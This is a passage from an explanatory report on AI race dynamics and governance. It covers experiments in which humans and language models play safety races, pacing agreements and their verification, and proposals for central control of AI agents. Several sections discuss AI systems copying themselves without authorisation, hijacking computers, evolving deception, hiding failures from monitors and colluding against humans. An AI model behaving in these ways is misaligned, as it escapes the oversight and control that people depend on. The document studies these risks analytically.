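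The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. But the pre-registered analysis allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others, and there the figure is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response could therefore come from differences between pairs.

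The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fear of falling behind is a plausible motive for playing unsafe, but this experiment gives only tentative evidence of it. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of playing unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. If the player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, players who were behind weren't significantly more likely to be unsafe.

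### The same race with language models

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays safe and another always plays unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but the conditionally safe strategy starts with a safe move and the more aggressive one starts with an unsafe move. When successful strategies spread quickly, the always-unsafe strategy is the most common at a maximum risk of 10%, the aggressive copying strategy at 60% and the conditionally safe strategy at 90%.

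In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues used this shift as a benchmark for language models playing the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table compares the share of unsafe choices for the benchmark, the human participants and the five models with published rates at each level of risk.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
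| Evolutionary benchmark | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Humans, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The evolutionary model predicts a shift from unsafe to conditionally safe play as the risk rises, but neither the humans nor these five language models fully showed it. The Gemini models became safer much more gradually than predicted. Claude Opus 5 came closer, playing unsafe in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. But its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played mostly safe at 60% risk, where the benchmark is almost entirely unsafe. The evolutionary model fits the human results only after its developers make selection 200 times weaker and add more random changes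 of strategy, so the fit is weak evidence of which strategies people used.

Some models resembled people on average but played differently. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was close to the human rate, but when Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, about half of its races fitted none of them, while human play appeared in all eleven. About 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. If this holds for models that companies use to make decisions, competition would have little variation to select from within one model but a great deal between models.

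A short instruction could also create variation in how safely the models played. Describing the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models given the full range of descriptions. In El and Zou's markets, training that rewarded winning customers worked against the honesty instructions. The models in this race were not trained on its results, so the instruction faced no such pressure. An operator that kept the executives who won would add that pressure.

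The models may not have understood the game well. Pham and colleagues audited a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same audit for the seven models they compared with humans. Presentation also affected play in one test, where giving players a card with the correct payoffs raised unsafe play from 52% to 61%, though the rules were the same.

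The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither pattern matches the steady rise in risk that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula gives for uninformed teams. But the comparison is a poor test of their model, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

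### From the games to real laboratories

Players in the experiments saw how much care their rivals had taken after every round, so they could stay safe for as long as the other side did. Real laboratories can't see this about their rivals, so voluntary restraint should be harder for them unless something like an audit supplies the information. Laboratories also have staff, regulators and reputations, and they have far more to lose than the £2 at stake for participants.

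In their review of the field, Han and colleagues note that existing models also largely assume the winner takes everything, whereas several AI developers can stay in business by offering different products at different prices. A company that expects to keep its customers even if it comes second has less reason to take risks to win.

The games also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong, which is only the winner in the experiments but everybody in *Racing to the Precipice*. Han and colleagues expect many of the worst risks of advanced AI to fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give developers some reason for caution. To the extent that the harm reaches other people, developers have less reason to be careful than the players in the experiments did.

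The experiments can still show whether people or language models behave as a theory assumes when given its incentives, and so far the people and models mostly haven't. The experiments can't give the probability that a laboratory will cut corners, and they haven't tested a remedy. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every participant in their study had a rival and faced the same contest for the prize, so the results can't show what effect less pressure would have.

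Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with the same software. Some pairs could split the prize equally regardless of who finished first, and others could race under a cap on the number of unsafe rounds. Applying the cap to only one player in each pair would show how much an exempt competitor gains.

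## Agreements to slow frontier AI development

From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic was under a self-imposed limit on AI development that its rivals didn't share. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Over the rest of the year, developers and governments argued about whether they could slow down together instead.

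### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

When Anthropic announced the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy itself (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

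Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). This condition resembles a result in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where a leader who can see everyone's capability takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else would make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep one.

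Anthropic's argument about competition is sound as far as it goes, but it was equally sound in 2023. The original pledge therefore makes sense mainly as a bet that rivals or governments would follow, and the bet failed. The critics are right that abandoning the pledge did harm, because a developer that drops a promise once keeping it becomes a disadvantage gives rivals a reason to discount its next one. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Whatever the merits of those revisions, competitors can't plan around a rule that Anthropic can rewrite within weeks.

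### A promise and a verified agreement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they cooperated. In a hypothetical version, two developers each choose whether to pace, taking time for safety work before each advance, or to race. Each gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each developer gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of 3.

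If the two developers promise each other to pace, none of these numbers change. Each still gains 1 by racing, whether or not it trusts its rival. A verified agreement adds a penalty, 2 in this example, which a developer that races incurs if it is detected, with probability d. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 − 2d | 1 − 2d |

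Pacing becomes the better choice in both columns once d exceeds 50%. At 40%, a lone racer expects 3.2, more than it would get by pacing. At 60%, it expects 2.8, which is less. But the penalty does not help a developer that paces while its rival races anyway, perhaps because the rival underestimates the chance of getting caught. That developer gets 0, while the racer still expects 2.8 at 60%. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed 6.7 before the developer that paced came out ahead.

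Within a country, a court or regulator can impose the penalty. Between countries, the likeliest penalty is that the other side starts racing too. Suppose that after each round there is a probability β that the race is still open, and that once one side catches the other racing, both race from then on. A developer that cheats gains 1 now, and if caught, it loses 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is β/(1 − β), so cheating doesn't pay if

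d > (1 − β) / 2β

If β, the weight developers place on future payoffs, is 0.9, a 6% chance of detecting violations is enough to sustain an agreement. At 0.5, the chance has to be above 50%, and below one third, even certain detection isn't enough. Agreements would therefore be harder to sustain if AI systems are about to speed up their own development, because one good round could decide the race before other developers can retaliate.

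The developers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, though. Suppose racing alone is so dangerous, even for the winner, that its payoff is 2.5 instead of 4. Each developer then prefers to pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Each needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but not the threat of a penalty. Whether an agreement needs sanctions as well as outside observers depends largely on which of these two games the developers think they are playing.

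### A letter, an essay and an accord

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later, the number of signatories had passed 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

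By September, Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier AI development, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI systems could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

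He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic bound itself only to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. (Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, whatever their motives.)

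Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would admit evaluators as well. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement on Musk's terms would do little to slow the race, since a developer could still use the withheld model to build the next one.

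Others opposed a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In his view, each company can judge for itself when to wait. That may work for dangers that would hurt the company first, but it doesn't help a company that would lose the market to a competitor by waiting. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto also quotes, said the proposal was meant to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

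On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord sets up no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

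None of these commitments limits how fast a company may advance, which helps explain how opponents of a slowdown could sign. In terms of the game, the accord might raise the detection probability a little, but it does not penalize racing.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

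The rules on what outside reviewers can publish matter as much as their access. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly challenge them without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

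People with access to a developer's internal systems can check things that no outsider could. If the developer promises to wait before using a new model to develop its successor, they can see whether it waited. They also see ordinary work, which a scheduled test doesn't show.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six evaluators are too few to audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as the precedent. Those supervisors also have more power than METR, because they can order changes and METR can only publish. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which invites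 the same leniency as letting developers hire their auditors.

### Anthropic's second attempt at restraint

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his proposals would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests and would require developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The speed limit might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one.

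Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days, and it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. For example, if a developer finished a new model every 120 days and needed it to start on the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The gap between what Amodei wants from everyone and what Anthropic does alone is roughly what one would expect from the game, because a developer can accept a small handicap alone but a large one only if its rivals share it.

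Investors didn't seem to mind the six-week delay. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the essay, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But one morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, and investors may have been pleased by something else in the announcement.

Amodei thinks restraint can also benefit the developer that shows it, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition rewards the safer developer with better staff, without a law. It rewards only practices that candidates can see and care about, and the evidence for this effect is his own account. He admits that the strategy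 works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if the "top" is still inadequate, the strategy mostly draws others into a race towards superintelligence.

### Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies would leave out China. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and to hold further talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share with each other.

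A hotline can stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could agree to. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

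The next round of talks was due in November, and the two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

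The most concrete result came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" is a loose word, and it raises the same difficulties as other rules on military oversight. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that could cover a great deal or very little. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were not yet settled.

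The two governments' commitments by then included no limit on training and no inspections. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

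### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

If the two countries did want a binding limit, they would need a way to check that both were complying. Most proposals start with computer chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips and only a few companies can make them. Governments could register each chip at the factory and record every later sale. Under the scheme in Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm how they had produced those weights, and governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

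Inspectors wouldn't have to examine many chips to detect a forbidden training run. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its registered chips for the run, and that examining any one of those chips would reveal it. Inspectors who examine 69 registered chips at random would have about a 50% chance of detecting the run, and examining 299 would give them about a 95% chance. These sample sizes hardly depend on how many chips the developer owns.

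Random sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. Developers already own large numbers of chips that nobody registered or designed to save such copies. Smugglers move others across borders, and China is building up its own production. A register of chip locations also may not show who is using the chips, since a developer can rent computing power in another country. A limit on computing power would need regular tightening too, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

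Inspecting data centres would catch some of what a register misses. The largest ones are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could check the chips against the register and look at how they are connected, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and these two uses look more alike with newer training methods, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. An inspector who examined the software closely enough to distinguish them would also see trade secrets, and perhaps military ones.

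Arms control is an encouraging precedent for verifying such agreements, though the weights of a trained model would be harder to inspect than missiles because they fit on a few disks. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stayed for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came through the gate.

Evaluators inside companies would complement these methods, since they can see what the chips at their sites are doing. But a developer that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If evaluators would detect 80% of violations at a declared site, while chip accounting and inspections would detect 20% of secret projects, the developer will choose a secret project and face a 20% chance of detection. At that probability, the game's penalty of 2 is too low to deter cheating, and it would have to be above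 5.

False accusations weaken an agreement too. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant developer with probability f, then pacing against a pacing rival is worth 3 − 2f, and the condition for pacing becomes d − f > 1/2. If inspectors catch 60% of violators but also accuse 20% of the innocent, racing is worth 2.8 and pacing only 2.6, so the agreement fails to deter racing. A government that relied on ambiguous signs, such as a sudden rise in a data centre's power use, could easily make too many false accusations to deter racing.

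The rule has to be one that an inspector can check. Amodei describes pacing as companies taking "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", but two honest inspectors could disagree about what is adequate. A 60-day waiting period or a limit on the computing power used in training is cruder but easier to verify. Even when outsiders see a delay, they can't easily tell whether the developer postponed a training run for safety or because its chips arrived late.

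### Secret projects, outsiders and lost benefits

People who doubt that such an agreement could work point to governments' record of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections, so the case is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against verified agreements. To matter, a hidden AI project would also need many thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, and skilled staff, any of whom might reveal it. Inspectors would only have to find it before it overtook the developers who had slowed down. These points about detection get weaker as training becomes more efficient, and they fail if a small project's AI can quickly improve itself.

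An agreement to slow AI development doesn't bind a country or company that never signs it. How much this matters depends on how far the outsider is behind the signatories. If the signatories have a nine-month lead and slow to half speed, an outsider that continues at full speed catches up after 18 months. The signatories could use that time for safety work and then speed up again. They might have longer if the outsider learns by copying their models, because it will slow down when they do.

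According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing the theft of models. This makes it safer for American companies to slow down together. But it gives Beijing a reason to see pacing as a way of keeping China behind, and a register of chips would need Beijing's cooperation. A world authority could in principle bind everyone, but that is a far larger proposal than a treaty between rivals. A more modest approach is to start with companies in one country and ask China only for commitments it would want to keep anyway, such as reporting runaway agents.

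Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a pause partly for this reason, but also because he refuses to let authoritarian states develop AI first and believes that companies can build it safely.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and that a catastrophe would wipe out all of them. A one-year delay then loses about 2% of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if the calculation also counts the deaths that a catastrophe would cause. However, patients who die during the year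 of delay gain nothing from the lower risk, and averaging the benefits over 50 years does not make up for their loss.

Amodei argues that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study. Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown inadequate even now. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A permanent ban would be easier to justify if no amount of extra time could make such systems safe. But it would have to be enforced for longer than a slowdown, against competitors with a growing incentive to break it.

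## A central authority over AI agents

A treaty to slow AI development lasts only as long as its members choose to obey it, because no higher authority can enforce it. A central authority would be strong enough to overrule any single company, government or AI agent. Hendrycks wants AI agents to police one another with human help. Müller and colleagues want people to have complete control over the copying of AI systems. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) examines the idea of a single decision-making power for the whole world. Nobody has built any of these, so the arguments for and against them rely on theory, analogy and history.

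### A coalition against the strongest agent

Hendrycks proposes that AI agents band together against any agent that tries to dominate them. He calls this the AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate violence. Human groups do the same thing, in what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and gets most of the mates. Boehm argued that human groups are less prone to this because their members band together and because weapons let a weak person kill a strong one.

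Agents with different goals would pool their power in a "Leviathan", since each is safer under common protection than at the mercy of the strongest. If one tried to seize control, the others might freeze its accounts or cut off its computing power. Hendrycks thinks regulation can help prevent malicious agents from appearing, but that a Leviathan is the best protection once they exist. He wants developers to build the technical means for agents to cooperate openly from the start, unlike the internet's designers, who left out security that decades of patches haven't fully made up for.

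The coalition works only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power tends to be very unequal. Suppose the second-strongest agent has half the power of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. Among 100 agents, the other 99 together have 4.2 times the leader's power, so they can restrain it even if agents holding three-quarters of that combined power don't join. But if power falls with the square of rank, so that the second agent has a quarter of the leader's power and the third has a ninth, all the others combined have less than two-thirds of the leader's power, however many there are.

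Members also need a reason to act. Suppose ten of twenty agents must act to stop a defector. Each agent that acts loses 1 point, and every agent loses 5 if the defector succeeds. An agent that expects ten others to act avoids the 1-point loss by staying out. Selection within the coalition therefore favours shirkers over enforcers, which weakens the coalition unless members also punish shirking. An agent that plans to defect also does best by cooperating until it is strong enough to win, so the coalition can't treat good behaviour by weak agents as proof of their intentions.

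A coalition that can overpower any agent may be able to overpower people too. Hendrycks says that collusion against humans would be catastrophic, so the coalition must keep depending on humans. He compares this to coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90% of the organic material they make. He suggests designing agents so that they can't function properly unless humans are doing well. He expects selection to eventually produce agents that get around this, so the design would mainly delay the problem.

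He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. This is in tension with the idea that agents would join the coalition for protection, since people could still delete a loyal member whenever they liked. An agent that cared about its survival might prefer allies who couldn't delete it.

### Control over reproduction

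Müller and colleagues would intervene before agents can multiply on their own. They describe a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and decide which systems reproduce, and an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. An example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them, though the programs stayed confined to the simulation.

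*Evolvable AI* recommends restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection to work against deception and loss of control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says humans must have centralised, "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction. Any weaker control would favour systems that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

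The institute's summary adds that AI is harder to breed safely than animals. Farmers have bred livestock that are easier to control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms, because they can pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves instead of waiting for random mutations. They would not need to be very intelligent to do harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals.

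Whether control has to be perfect depends on how fast escaped agents multiply. In an invented example, an escaped agent copies itself every ten days on average, and the authorities take an average of five days to find and delete each agent. Each escape then leads to one further copy on average before all the copies are deleted, so the authorities keep control even though some agents escape.

Now suppose that one copy in a hundred is a variant that takes 12.5 days to find. Such a variant multiplies faster than the authorities can delete it and has a 20% chance of founding a line that never dies out. The risk from one escape is only about 0.2%, but after roughly 350 escapes there is about a 50% chance that at least one such line exists. This supports the warning about resistance. It also suggests that the authorities can aim for less than perfection, by keeping escapes rare and deleting even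 the best-hidden variants faster than they multiply.

### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

Maarten Boudry, who wrote *The Selfish Machine?* with Simon Friederich, thinks *Evolvable AI* exaggerates how close uncontrolled evolution is. He answered the paper, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in a letter to *PNAS*, the journal that published it. The letter, "Domesticated, not feral", condenses his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

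Their leading example of a technique that comes close to an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents use a language model to produce new versions of themselves. Boudry regards this as breeding because an agent's success in reproducing depends mostly on its scores on two sets of programming problems, both of which people chose.

Müller and colleagues objected that no single breeder controls models that anyone can download, since thousands of users copy and modify them for their own ends. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. Someone might breed an addictive AI system, but he compares such a system to a cigarette, whose harm comes from the people who designed it to sell.

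He also denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, so its record is weak evidence about agents that can use bank accounts and run other agents.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Statistics support the point about tests. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

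Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited flaws in other machines to copy themselves without authorisation. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They would plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

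In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this principle covers the harms of a new technology but leaves out the harms of going without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may deserve special caution, but doubts that machine-learning experts are the best judges of whether AI will develop drives of its own.

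Boudry also objects to calling language models deceptive. A moth's false markings help its genes to spread, he argues, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But he says in the earlier essay that laboratories retrain models that appear to deceive. If so, deception does affect what the next models are like, and retraining works only against the deception that laboratories notice. El and Zou's simulated markets showed how training for customers' approval can instead increase deception.

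The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he expects some to escape eventually. He predicts a long contest, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems hunt feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, while an AI agent needs people only as long as people supply its chips and electricity.

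### One power for the whole world

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code would qualify if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. Such a code comes close to the AI Leviathan, which would be a singleton if nobody anywhere could defeat or leave it.

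Bostrom argues that a singleton could change which traits succeed across an entire population. He develops this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he imagines digital minds that compete by copying themselves. Those that only work and reproduce outnumber those that also spend time on love, play or art, until nothing that people value is left. He concludes that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Hendrycks describes a similar outcome, which he calls fitness convergence, where the surviving AI systems value only their own spread.

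A policy such as a tax on ruthless agents has to be global, because any agents that escape it keep multiplying. At the ratio of 1.10 used earlier for deceptive agents, the descendants of one untaxed agent in a million would make up half the population after about 145 rounds. A singleton would leave nowhere for agents to escape the tax. It would also have no enemy of comparable strength, which would end the arms race that pushes commanders to hand control to their weapons.

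Bostrom concedes that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation does. A badly governed country today may lose ground to its rivals or lose people to emigration, and better societies abroad may inspire its reformers. A singleton would have no outside world to correct it. It might also be permanent, if surveillance and other technologies let it suppress every challenge.

Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, particularly if one country tried to do so by force. Bostrom still thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. He thinks a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

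### Selection inside the authority

Even a power without rivals has to delegate. Hendrycks uses the term "goal subordination" for when an agent has the right goal but can't achieve it because other agents, including its own subordinates, have different goals. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another federal agency was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Departments within a company also try to make themselves indispensable, and agents that share a job assigned by an AI system could do the same.

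Even if AI agents agree on goals, together they could produce a result that none of them intended. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can similarly become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity.

Price's equation helps to show what central power would change. For a population divided into equal groups, such as countries, and again assuming faithful copying, it becomes

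Δz̄ = [Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov_in(w, z))] / w̄

Here W and Z are each group's average fitness and average trait, and Cov_in is the covariance among the members of one group. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them. If there is only one group, the first term is zero, but the second remains. A singleton would end the competition between countries, which rewards them for building dangerous weapons but also makes badly governed countries fall behind.

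The remaining selection could be fast. An authority might give more work to the monitoring units with the fewest recorded failures. If units that hide their failures start as 1% of the total and grow 5% faster than honest ones at each review, they become the majority after about 94 reviews. That takes most of a century if the units are government offices with annual budgets, but about three months if they are AI agents and the authority reassigns their work every day.

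Competition can also affect an authority that has no competitors, through the companies it relies on. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs in the United States, let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

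A central authority with no rivals (a singleton) can choose slower and more honest monitors without being overtaken. It could reward units for reporting their own failures and check a sample of their work. However, officials would still compete for budgets and promotion, and some would gain by hiding bad news. An authority that nobody can replace has less reason to fix this than a government that could lose an election or a war.

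### Tyranny, error and permanence

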